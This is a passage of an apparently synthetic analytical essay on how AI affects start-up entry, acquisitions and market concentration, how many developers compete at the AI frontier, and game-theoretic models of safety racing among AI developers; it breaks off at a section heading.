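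This is closer to automated research than most of the evidence on entry, and it supports the case for entrenchment. However, the sample includes only listed firms, so it would miss a start-up that was taking customers from them. AI in the 2010s also needed specialists and large amounts of a firm's own data, whereas a start-up can rent a language model without either. In Firooz and colleagues' model, the 2010s come before the peak in concentration. Large firms still lead in adoption. Hiring Lab finds that almost half of the largest 1% of firms have adopted AI, although adoption has grown faster among smaller firms since 2018.

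Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that inventing AI, using it, building it in-house and buying it are different activities, and that data on one can lead to different conclusions from data on another. A two-person start-up that does everything with Claude scores zero on a count of AI specialists. A measure based on an industry's tasks gives every firm in it the same score, including those that have never used AI. Large firms could therefore have gained most from employing AI specialists while small ones gained most from renting AI. Babina and colleagues got similar results when they added purchased AI software to their measure, but that software dated from the 2010s.

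A University of Maryland summary of newer research, also titled *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, suggests that listed firms now get more out of AI than they used to. From 2018 to 2024, an extra standard deviation of AI investment was associated with about one percentage point more productivity growth a year. The gains took several years to build up and came mainly through knowledge embedded in the firm's own systems, data and ways of working. A new firm can't rent that knowledge, but it also has no old systems to rebuild.

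The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) uses several firm-level datasets and finds that adopting non-generative AI was not associated with a significant increase in market power. Patenting AI was associated with faster growth in mark-ups, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is often the product. This may be partly because firms with rising mark-ups have more money for research. If the link does reflect the value of AI, most of the extra profit goes to the firms that own the technology, and a retailer or drug company that only uses it should expect less. The OECD's evidence on generative AI is only descriptive, and it shows both openings for smaller firms and advantages for firms that were already more capable.

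### When a start-up sells instead of competing

A start-up with a good invention can license it to an incumbent or sell the whole company instead of trying to displace established firms. Joshua Gans, David Hsu and Scott Stern studied this choice in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (2002), using a survey of 118 American start-up projects. Start-ups were more likely to work with incumbents if they had patents, if they had venture capitalists who could broker a deal, or if the complementary assets they needed were expensive to build.

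As Salant pointed out about patents, a start-up and an incumbent can both gain from a deal that avoids competition. The deal also saves the cost of a second sales force. But the start-up has to show the incumbent how the invention works, and without a patent the incumbent might copy it and pay nothing.

Suppose an incumbent would earn $120 million from a start-up's invention if it had no rival. If the start-up enters the market instead, the incumbent earns $60 million and the start-up earns $50 million minus the cost of entering. If they make a deal, they split the gain equally. If the incumbent copies the invention during the talks, the start-up gets nothing.

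| Cost of entering the market | Start-up's profit if it competes | Price if it sells | Risk of copying above which it should compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | $50 million | 20% |
| $20 million | $30 million | $45 million | 33% |
| $40 million | $10 million | $35 million | 71% |

AI could make start-ups more willing to compete with incumbents instead of selling to them. It can lower the cost of entering a market, for example by doing the work of a support team, and it can make it riskier to show an invention to an incumbent, because the incumbent's AI agents could copy it overnight. Entry costs should fall most in software. A new drug still has to go through trials, so most small drug companies will probably keep selling or licensing their discoveries.

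However, an incumbent can also copy a product after its launch. If agents can reverse-engineer it within weeks, the start-up will never earn the $50 million, and a quick sale may be its best option. Gans, Hsu and Stern's results are more than 20 years old and come from a small sample of projects funded by venture capital or government research grants. They are therefore a better guide to what affects the choice than to how many start-ups will sell today.

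The OECD finds that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups. CSET's *Acquiring AI Companies* counted 225 American mergers and acquisitions involving AI companies in 2014, 828 in 2021 and 494 in 2023, with large technology companies among the most frequent buyers. The share of purchases made by companies outside AI rose from 10% in 2014 to 45% in 2023, although most of these buyers were still technology companies. These counts alone do not show whether start-ups are becoming more likely to sell. If the number of purchases doubles while the number of start-ups triples, a start-up is less likely than before to be bought by an incumbent.

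The prospect of a sale also helps new firms raise money. An investor may back a start-up that has no chance of overtaking Microsoft if Microsoft might buy it. Stopping such purchases would keep more start-ups independent, but fewer might be founded. A founder who hopes to sell also has reason to build something that fits an incumbent's products rather than something that would make them obsolete.

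### Buying a rival to stop its product

Some incumbents buy a start-up to end its work. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tracked the development of more than 16,000 drug projects. An acquired project was less likely to continue if it overlapped with a drug the buyer already had. The difference was greatest when the buyer had little competition or a long time left on its own patent, which is when a new rival would have reduced its profits most. The researchers estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to end the target's project. Such deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify the competition authorities.

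Most purchases of drug start-ups were therefore not attempts to eliminate a rival. Buyers' motives are harder to determine in other industries, where there is no public record of each project. *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, an OECD study of 60 countries from 2001 to 2021, used patents instead. Start-ups patented less after an incumbent bought them, and the buyers did not patent more to make up for it. The buyers may have shut down the research, or patenting might have slowed anyway, since a start-up is most attractive to buyers after a run of inventions. The start-up's staff may also have moved from inventing products to preparing them for sale.

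Cheap research should make killer acquisitions less worthwhile. Suppose a rival product would cost an incumbent $40 million a year in lost profit. If another rival would take five years to appear, stopping the first is worth up to $200 million, ignoring interest. If another start-up could build an equivalent product in six months, stopping the first is worth only up to $20 million. An incumbent that kept buying rivals would also encourage more start-ups to build the same product in the hope of being bought. In drugs, the next rival must repeat years of trials, so killer acquisitions will remain useful for longer there than in software.

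When an incumbent buys a start-up to use its product, it gets the invention and the people behind it, and it may be able to sell the product to more customers than the start-up could have reached. The public gets the invention too, though perhaps at a higher price than if the two firms had competed.

### How little of the evidence concerns automated research

Almost all the evidence on entry is about AI as a general assistant. Bena and colleagues found that start-ups using AI internally used it most often for engineering, marketing and operations. Most of the data end in 2024 or early 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Gallacher's data run to March 2026 but include every kind of business, so someone who uses ChatGPT to write a business plan for a tutoring company adds to the count without automating any research.

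Entry also rose most in industries that need little laboratory work. In China, the increase was largest in fields such as retail, business services and online platforms, while entry into manufacturing and construction fell slightly. In the United States, applications to start manufacturing businesses were 7% lower in March 2026 than in October 2022. This pattern fits the argument that factories and laboratories still protect incumbents. But it would also fit the simpler explanation that chatbots were not yet much help with technical work such as designing a battery.

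One widely cited study of AI in a corporate laboratory should not be used as evidence. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper on more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company. It claimed that those given an AI tool for designing materials discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. Even genuine figures from a single large company could not have shown whether the tool would help the company's challengers more.

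The closest evidence is the link that Babina and colleagues found between AI and new products, but in the 2010s people did the research and AI helped them make predictions. An AI developer could test the effect of automated research directly by giving research agents to randomly selected start-ups and established firms in the same industry, then following their inventions and sales for several years. If the start-ups invented more but their sales did not grow, the obstacle would be reaching customers. If they sold their inventions to the established firms, automated research would have produced more innovation without displacing those firms.

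## How many developers compete at the AI frontier

A start-up that rents its research agents can bargain harder if ten developers sell good ones than if two do. Counts of AI developers range from two to 85, depending on what they include. The OECD counts developers of language models and, separately, developers that offer the best quality at a given price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counts developers whose models have ever appeared on the OpenRouter marketplace. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition regulator, reports shares of use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

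| What the count includes | Source | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Any model ever offered on OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues | 85 in December 2025, up from 43 in January |
| Any language model | OECD | 47 in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024 |
| Any closed model ever offered on OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues | 10 in December 2025, unchanged since April |
| The best quality at some price | OECD | 8, up from 2 three years earlier |
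| Over 84% of the use of AI agents | Autorité de la concurrence | 3 in May 2026 |
| The top capability score | Hong | 2 in November 2026 |

The longest list is the least useful measure of competition at the frontier. It is cumulative, so a developer stays on it after it stops developing models, and the total would keep rising even if many developers closed. Of the 85 developers, 75 release open-weight models, and some of those only modify models that others trained.

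### Who is close to the top score

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the other model at the top. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, which Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) described as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

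Anthropic's score rose by 19 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Fable 5.2 in November, so eight points is about four months of progress. There are two frontier developers if "frontier" means within a month of the leader, and at least four if it means within four months. The wider definition adds Google and Moonshot, whose open-weight Kimi model trails by about three months.

Which developer leads also depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra 167 to 164 on software, although Astra had the higher overall score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering eleven fields, including biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. Two developers can both survive more easily when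 their models have different strengths.

### Why places on the price-quality frontier last only months

To build its frontier, the OECD gives each language model a quality score based on common benchmarks, then finds the cheapest model available each month at each level of quality.

| Model | Quality | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $10.00 | Yes, because no model is better |
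| B | 80 | $4.00 | Yes, because every better model costs more |
| C | 75 | $5.00 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 50 | $0.20 | Yes, because every better model costs more |

D's developer counts as much as A's, even though it may be years from building anything as good. The OECD's count of eight developers therefore does not mean that all eight could build the most capable model.

If a rival launches a model with a quality of 82 for $3, B drops off the frontier. This happens often because prices fall fast. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 6% a month. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. If the prices of competing models fall 6% a month, a model that launches 30% cheaper than anything as good would lose its advantage in about six months.

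Price per token can also be a misleading measure of what a model costs to use. The OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a model with half the price per token is still more expensive if it needs three times as many tokens.

The most popular models change quickly too. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching between models easy, and many of its customers are start-ups, so turnover is probably higher there than elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues warn that shares on OpenRouter do not represent the global market. They also found that most firms using several models relied on one for more than 90% of their use.

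A new leading model does not always mean a new leading developer. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mainly drew use away from older versions of Sonnet, and rival developers lost little.

### Why use is more concentrated than supply

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold over 84% of the market for AI agents. PPC Land attributes this figure to worldwide data from the research firm Sensor Tower. Even if the three had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 2,350, above the estimate of about 2,090 for model services.

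The Autorité de la concurrence explains this by distinguishing entry from expansion. A newcomer can build an agent on another company's model, but it has to reach users and pay for their usage. In an example from the regulator, reported by PPC Land, a multi-step task by an agent cost about $1.20 in 2026, whereas a single chatbot response cost 4 cents in 2023. At those rates, a newcomer that gave away a million agent tasks a day to attract users would spend about $1.2 million a day, compared with $40,000 for a million chatbot responses.

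The regulator also stresses the advantage of companies that can offer an agent to their existing users, as Microsoft does in Office and Meta does in WhatsApp. That advantage has not been enough to put Microsoft or Meta among the three leaders, and OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders without an office suite or a messaging service of their own.

There is more room for competitors below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues ranked all the tokens used on OpenRouter by the quality of the model that produced them. In December 2025, a token at the 90th percentile came from a model scoring about 0.6, while the best available model scored over 0.7. Most customers were evidently content with cheaper models. They used much weaker models for translation, for example, than for programming.

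### How many developers the inputs can support

The markets for AI's inputs are more concentrated than the market for models. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023 and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and one forecast for 2026 is $660 billion.

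What developers must pay limits how many can compete. These figures do not limit the number directly, because Nvidia can sell chips to fifty developers as easily as to five. Suppose customers pay a total of $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. The market can then support five frontier developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for training, while the surplus from customers triples each year, there will be room for only three developers after three years. If the two growth rates were swapped, there would be room for seven.

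A small difference between the two growth rates therefore matters a great deal, and nobody can forecast either rate that precisely. Even a bigger market may not support more developers if, as in Sutton's account, developers spend the extra revenue trying to be the best.

Compute is also unevenly spread between countries. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, although the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site's computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it held.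 Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei site.

The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as the Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Yet the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American one. One site is just part of a country's supply, and Chinese developers have had other help. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that they have used smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in neighbouring countries, and the output of American models, and that the US government and the American developers moved against all three in November 2026. If the lag stays near three months through 2027, compute limits the number of frontier developers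 less than the spending figures suggest. If it grows to a year, most counts of frontier developers will exclude the Chinese ones.

### Why young industries fill up and then empty

Growth in the number of developers may not last. Many industries, including cars, televisions and penicillin, attracted many firms early on and then lost most of them, even as sales kept growing. Economists call this loss of firms a shakeout.

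In 1996 the economist Steven Klepper explained this pattern with the cost-spreading argument that he and Wesley Cohen had developed. When a product is new, its price is high and even a small firm can make money. Firms then look for cheaper ways to produce it, which benefit the larger firms most. Fast growth is expensive, so firms expand gradually and the early ones stay larger. As they expand, the price falls until newcomers, which have to start small, cannot make a profit, and entry stops. The price keeps falling, and the smallest and least capable firms leave.

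In Klepper's account, the survivors are mostly firms that entered early and were good at innovation. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, give luck a larger role. In their model, small firms produce at high cost until they discover, at random times, how to produce at scale. Once enough firms have succeeded, the others have little to gain by staying and leave. AI so far fits this model somewhat better. Google was early, but Anthropic and xAI started late and still reached the top ranks.

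The model gives reason for caution about the OECD's jump from 9 developers to 47, because a crowded market can be close to a shakeout. Entry can be strongest just before the shakeout, since a late entrant has less time to wait for the prize. Small firms may also keep operating at a loss because each hopes that another will quit first.

Beraja and Buera looked for signs of this in 155 American digital and AI industries, using data on firms with venture capital. In almost all of them, the number of active firms had peaked in recent years, which they take to mean the industries are young. It could also mean some of them are about to shrink, since the count looks much the same just before a shakeout as in the middle of a long rise.

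The size gap between firms is a better guide to how sharp a shakeout might be. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was 40 times as large as one at the 10th. Among American car makers, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked. In the model, larger gaps produce more sudden shakeouts because small firms earn little from their current sales and stay only for the chance of becoming large. In one simulation, most of the small firms left at once when their unit costs were only twice those of large firms.

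### What automated research would do to the timing

Many firms entered the American car industry over two decades, and it did not become concentrated until around the Second World War. Digital industries have concentrated faster. Search engines appeared in the mid-1990s, and Google was the most popular by the early 2000s. Automated research could further shorten the time an industry takes to concentrate.

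Suppose forty small developers each have a 2% chance a year of reaching large scale, and newcomers replace those that succeed. One succeeds every 15 months on average, so three successes take an average of just under four years. If AI agents double each developer's chance, that average falls to less than two years.

Faster research could also increase the number of large developers. Suppose a small developer loses $1 billion a year until it becomes large. Each large developer would earn $1.5 billion a year if there were four of them, $600 million if there were five and $200 million if there were six. At an interest rate of 5%, fourth place is worth $30 billion. A 5% chance each year of winning it is worth $1.5 billion, which is more than the annual loss, so a small developer would try. Fifth place is worth $12 billion, and a 5% chance of winning it is worth only $600 million, so nobody would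 try. If AI raises the chance to 15%, a year of trying for fifth place is worth $1.8 billion, and the market ends up with five large developers instead of four. It stops at five because a 15% chance of sixth place is worth only $600 million.

This example follows the logic of Beraja and Buera's model, but the model assumes that a large firm stops improving. If AI agents also speed up the leaders' research, the scale needed to compete with them would keep rising, and a small developer's chance of reaching it may not rise at all. In Klepper's account, the effect also depends on what agents do. They would erode early entrants' head start if they help a firm grow quickly, but they would help the firms with the most output if they find more cost savings.

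A shakeout may not be final either. Beraja and Buera mention an older model in which a mature industry gets a new opportunity to innovate, which brings in a new wave of firms. A new way of building AI could also bring in new firms, particularly if it made the leaders' data centres less useful.

Beraja and Buera conclude that where firms differ greatly in scale, governments can wait to see whether an industry becomes too concentrated, provided they commit to acting if it does. Small firms that expect support later have a reason to stay in the market now. This conclusion is less reassuring if a shakeout takes two years, because a competition case can take longer.

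### Gahntz's four markets and Wheeler's bust

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) lays out four scenarios for the future of the AI market, based on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one. The last column of the table is an inference from Gahntz's descriptions.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Number of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
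| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Many, but few in each field |
| Big AI | No | High | A few |

"Generic AI" resembles the market for drugs after their patents expire, and "Brent Crude AI" resembles the market for oil, which is expensive to extract but much the same whoever drills for it. "Brent Crude AI" and "Big AI" have similar numbers of developers, but the developers have more power in "Big AI". Gahntz thinks that only "Big AI" would justify the leading developers' present valuations, because it is the only scenario in which they could charge much more than their costs. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios.

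The market is now somewhere between the two expensive scenarios. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet customers still buy the closed ones. That suggests models are not yet interchangeable, although some of the premium may be for reputation or support. Cheap automated research could move the market towards the low-capital scenarios, but only if it reduces the cost of keeping up with rivals, not just of matching what they did last year.

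A financial crash could also reduce the number of developers. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those that hit the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Suppose a developer borrows $50 billion to build data centres, then loses its investors' confidence and has to sell the data centres for $10 billion. The buyer would need cash at a time when it is hard to raise. Google, which has profits from advertising, would be better placed to buy than a developer that relies on investors, so the developers that gain from a bust might not be those with the best models.

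Cheap assets can help challengers too. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies could use fibre-optic cable that others had gone bankrupt laying. But AI chips go out of date much faster than cable or railway track, so a challenger would have only a few years to raise the money and make use of them. Regulators would also be in a difficult position, because a failing developer might close if they blocked its sale.

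### When to expect two developers, eight or many

The frontier will probably narrow to one or two developers if leads in automated research compound and the leaders keep their best models to themselves. The same could happen without a compounding lead if the cost of staying at the frontier rises faster than revenue for several years, or if a bust removes the developers that depend on investors. The minimum is more likely to be two than one, because the American and Chinese governments would each have reason to support a domestic developer even if it lost money.

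The most likely number of developers at the AI frontier over the next few years is three to eight. This requires rivals to stay within a few months of the leader, customers to want models with different strengths, and several developers to have backers who can afford tens of billions of dollars a year. All of these conditions held in late 2026. The lower half of the range is more likely because three developers already account for most usage and some developers on the price-quality frontier compete mainly on price.

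Many developers could compete at the frontier only if building a leading model became much cheaper relative to what customers pay. That might happen if small experiments predicted the behaviour of large models well, or if progress slowed so much that followers caught up. Many firms that use AI, though, may no longer need a frontier model. If last year's model can do the research a battery start-up needs, the start-up can choose among all the developers that have since matched it.

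## What the number of frontier developers does to racing

Racing means cutting safety effort to be first or to keep up. When there are more developers at the frontier, each has more rivals to worry about, and in most models a frontier with eight developers is more prone to racing than one with two. But in some of those models, two closely matched developers can race harder than one leader with many distant followers.

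### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many safety precautions to take. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
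| c | A team's capability | 0 to µ, with every value equally likely |
| s | The precautions a team takes, which equal its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins | 0 to 1 |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team loses if a rival succeeds instead | 0 to 1 |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with skimping on safety | Above 0 |

If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e. If it is not, everyone gets 0. When the enmity e is 1, a rival winning with a safe AI is as bad for a team as a disaster.

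Suppose enmity is 1 and two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the stronger team takes every precaution, it scores 0.5. The weaker team can beat that by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, which gives it nearly a 70% chance of success instead of none. The stronger team therefore has to lower its own safety, but only to 0.3, because it then scores 1.2, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

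In general, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety in the example would be 0.6. The weaker team would benefit somewhat from the leader's success, so it would have less reason to gamble.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for when teams know nobody's capability, when they know only their own, and when they know everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

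| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every column. When teams know nothing, this happens because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while skimping on safety still improves its chances by the same amount. The increase gets smaller as the number of teams grows, so going from two teams to five adds more danger than going from five to eight.

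Hostility can matter more than the number of teams. With five teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk to between 20% and 45%, depending on what the teams know. In each case, the risk is lower than with three teams and enmity at 1.

### Two close rivals or one leader with eight distant followers

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams affects the leader's safety. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.8 and eight followers have 0.7 or less. The gap is at least 1.1, so the leader takes every precaution. If the leader instead has a single rival with a capability of 1.75, its safety falls to 0.05 and disaster is almost certain.

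Extra teams increase the danger in this case only because they make a close second more likely. With µ at 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.22 when there are eight. The model assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others', but AI developers copy one another, so they are probably closer together than it implies for any given number of teams. In late 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level. By this logic, shutting down half of the other developers would not have relieved the pressure on those two.

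More teams can even make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. But adding teams lowers the risk only when capability matters much more than cutting corners, and in those cases the risk is already low.

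The model probably understates the danger from distant followers because, in it, only the winner can cause a disaster. If each of nine developers instead had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 17%. Two close rivals would pose the same total risk only if each had about a 9% chance. How close the developers are therefore matters most when the danger comes from the most capable AI, while the number of developers matters most when a much weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe.

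A follower may also take more risks than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but that a more capable and very hostile one may gamble.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in a game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes this kind of race, in which two companies choose each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The company that finishes ahead wins 100 points, but if it has taken unsafe steps, it may lose everything in a setback. If both always play safe, each can expect 59 points. A company that switches to unsafe steps can expect about 122 if it avoids a setback, so switching raises its expected score unless the chance of a setback is above 52%. Between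 52% and 92%, the companies can settle into either both playing safe or both taking unsafe steps. The game is a poor model of a shared catastrophe because the setback hurts only the winner.

### When developers also choose how fast to go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves a developer's chance of becoming the market leader but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all.

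| Developers | Share of compute for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, all following one rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set how strongly the market rewards arriving early so that three developers would use half their compute for capability research. The other rows are the model's predictions for a different number of developers or a different rule.

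Adding a developer makes the others race harder for two reasons. Each developer's slowdown removes a smaller share of the total danger, and each has one more rival to win the market from. With three developers, each will accept a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (all the monthly risks added together) by at least 8.3 percentage points. A rule that covered all three would be worth following even if it lowered the hazard by only 0.25 points a month.

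These results assume that five developers moving at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race peaks at three developers and then weakens, because the prize shrinks relative to what all the developers together stand to lose. Total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five, because more developers could cause a catastrophe.

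*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by holding the industry's total resources constant. It finds that dividing them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Racing can be rational because a firm that stops on its own gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the danger from its rivals.

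Close rivals do not always race, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low, and pacing is the only one if it is high. In pacing, firms with equal capability stay near the threshold and wait for it to rise. If the risk is intermediate, either can happen.

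Suppose two equally advanced firms each see profits grow by 4% a year if both race and by 2% if both keep to the threshold. If racing carries a disaster risk of more than 2% a year, both are better off keeping to the threshold. But neither firm can remove the risk by stopping alone, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. Each firm holds back partly because it expects the other to start racing if it races.

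That should be harder to sustain among eight developers, since any one of them could restart the race. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also suggests that trust matters a great deal. Two rational firms rarely race for ever if each can see the other stop and is confident that the other is rational. A developer might have that confidence in one familiar competitor but not in all seven rivals.

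### Whether it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The two results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, and they skimp on it if they learn that they are close. Firms that keep watching each other can also use the information to check whether a rival is holding back. AI developers are more like these firms, except that they cannot test models that their rivals keep internal.

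Emery-Xu, Park and Trager revised the earlier result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, even for a race in which nobody can respond later. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may compete more. Public information usually lowers the overall risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Even if developers know roughly how their public models compare, more information about internal models could prevent a race started by a mistaken fear of being behind.

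### What cheaper compute does to safety spending

In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, developers choose their speed but not how much to spend on safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can make its AI harder to keep safe.

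Let α be the percentage by which safety improves when safety compute rises by 1%, and β the same for performance. Let θ be the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. For identical developers, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is a θ of 1, and a developer has 9-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster. If compute becomes cheap enough for the developer to use four times as much on both safety and capability, the odds improve to about 13 to 1 when θ is 0.5 and worsen to about 6 to 1 when θ is 1.5. Automated research could have a similar effect by making both kinds of work cheaper. Whether the race becomes safer then depends on whether safety work can keep up with the extra capability, even if the number of developers stays the same.

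Jensen and colleagues also examined subsidizing one developer's compute. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, but a very large one can make it as unlikely as the government wants, because a developer that nobody can catch no longer needs to put performance first and can spend its cheap compute on safety. When θ is high, meaning that better performance makes safety much harder, helping a weaker developer catch up is often worse than helping the stronger one, because close rivals cut corners. When θ is low, helping the weaker one can be better, since a developer that has fallen behind is otherwise tempted to skimp on safety. When θ is very high, a moderate subsidy to either developer is worse than no subsidy.

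Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that developers care only about winning. A developer that earns more by launching sooner may keep hurrying even after its last rival gives up.

### Compounding and fading leads

If a lead in automated research compounds, a small advantage today could become permanent. That would make the lead more valuable and give developers more reason to race before anyone had secured it. In Gan's model, arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5. Doubling the importance of an early arrival raises this multiple to about 6 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Halving it lowers the multiple to about 1.6 and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling changes the risk less than halving does, partly because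 developers reach the model's speed limit.

Once one developer is far enough ahead, the race may end and the winner can slow down. If the lead fades instead, losing does less harm, but the pressure from close rivals persists. The 2013 formula can compare the two cases because its enmity term is what a team loses when a rival succeeds. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Stage of the race | Lead over second place | Loss if a rival succeeds | Leader's safety |
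|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding lead, early | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Compounding lead, late | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Fading lead, at any time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In this example, a compounding lead makes the race more dangerous if the dangerous AI arrives early and safer if it arrives late. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger in an 18-month race comes in the last three months. To reduce that danger, a developer would need a comfortable lead before then and would have to use it to slow down. Using the lead to enter other industries sooner would make the developer money but would not make the race safer.

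Faster copying makes a lead fade sooner, but it does not always reduce racing. If developers published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow down as much as under a common rule. Copying now takes roughly three or four months, which keeps rivals close but still leaves a head start worth racing for. If a few months are enough to win large customers or sign contracts for chips, racing could be worse than it would be with either immediate or very slow copying.

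### What OpenAI's slowdown and cancelled model show

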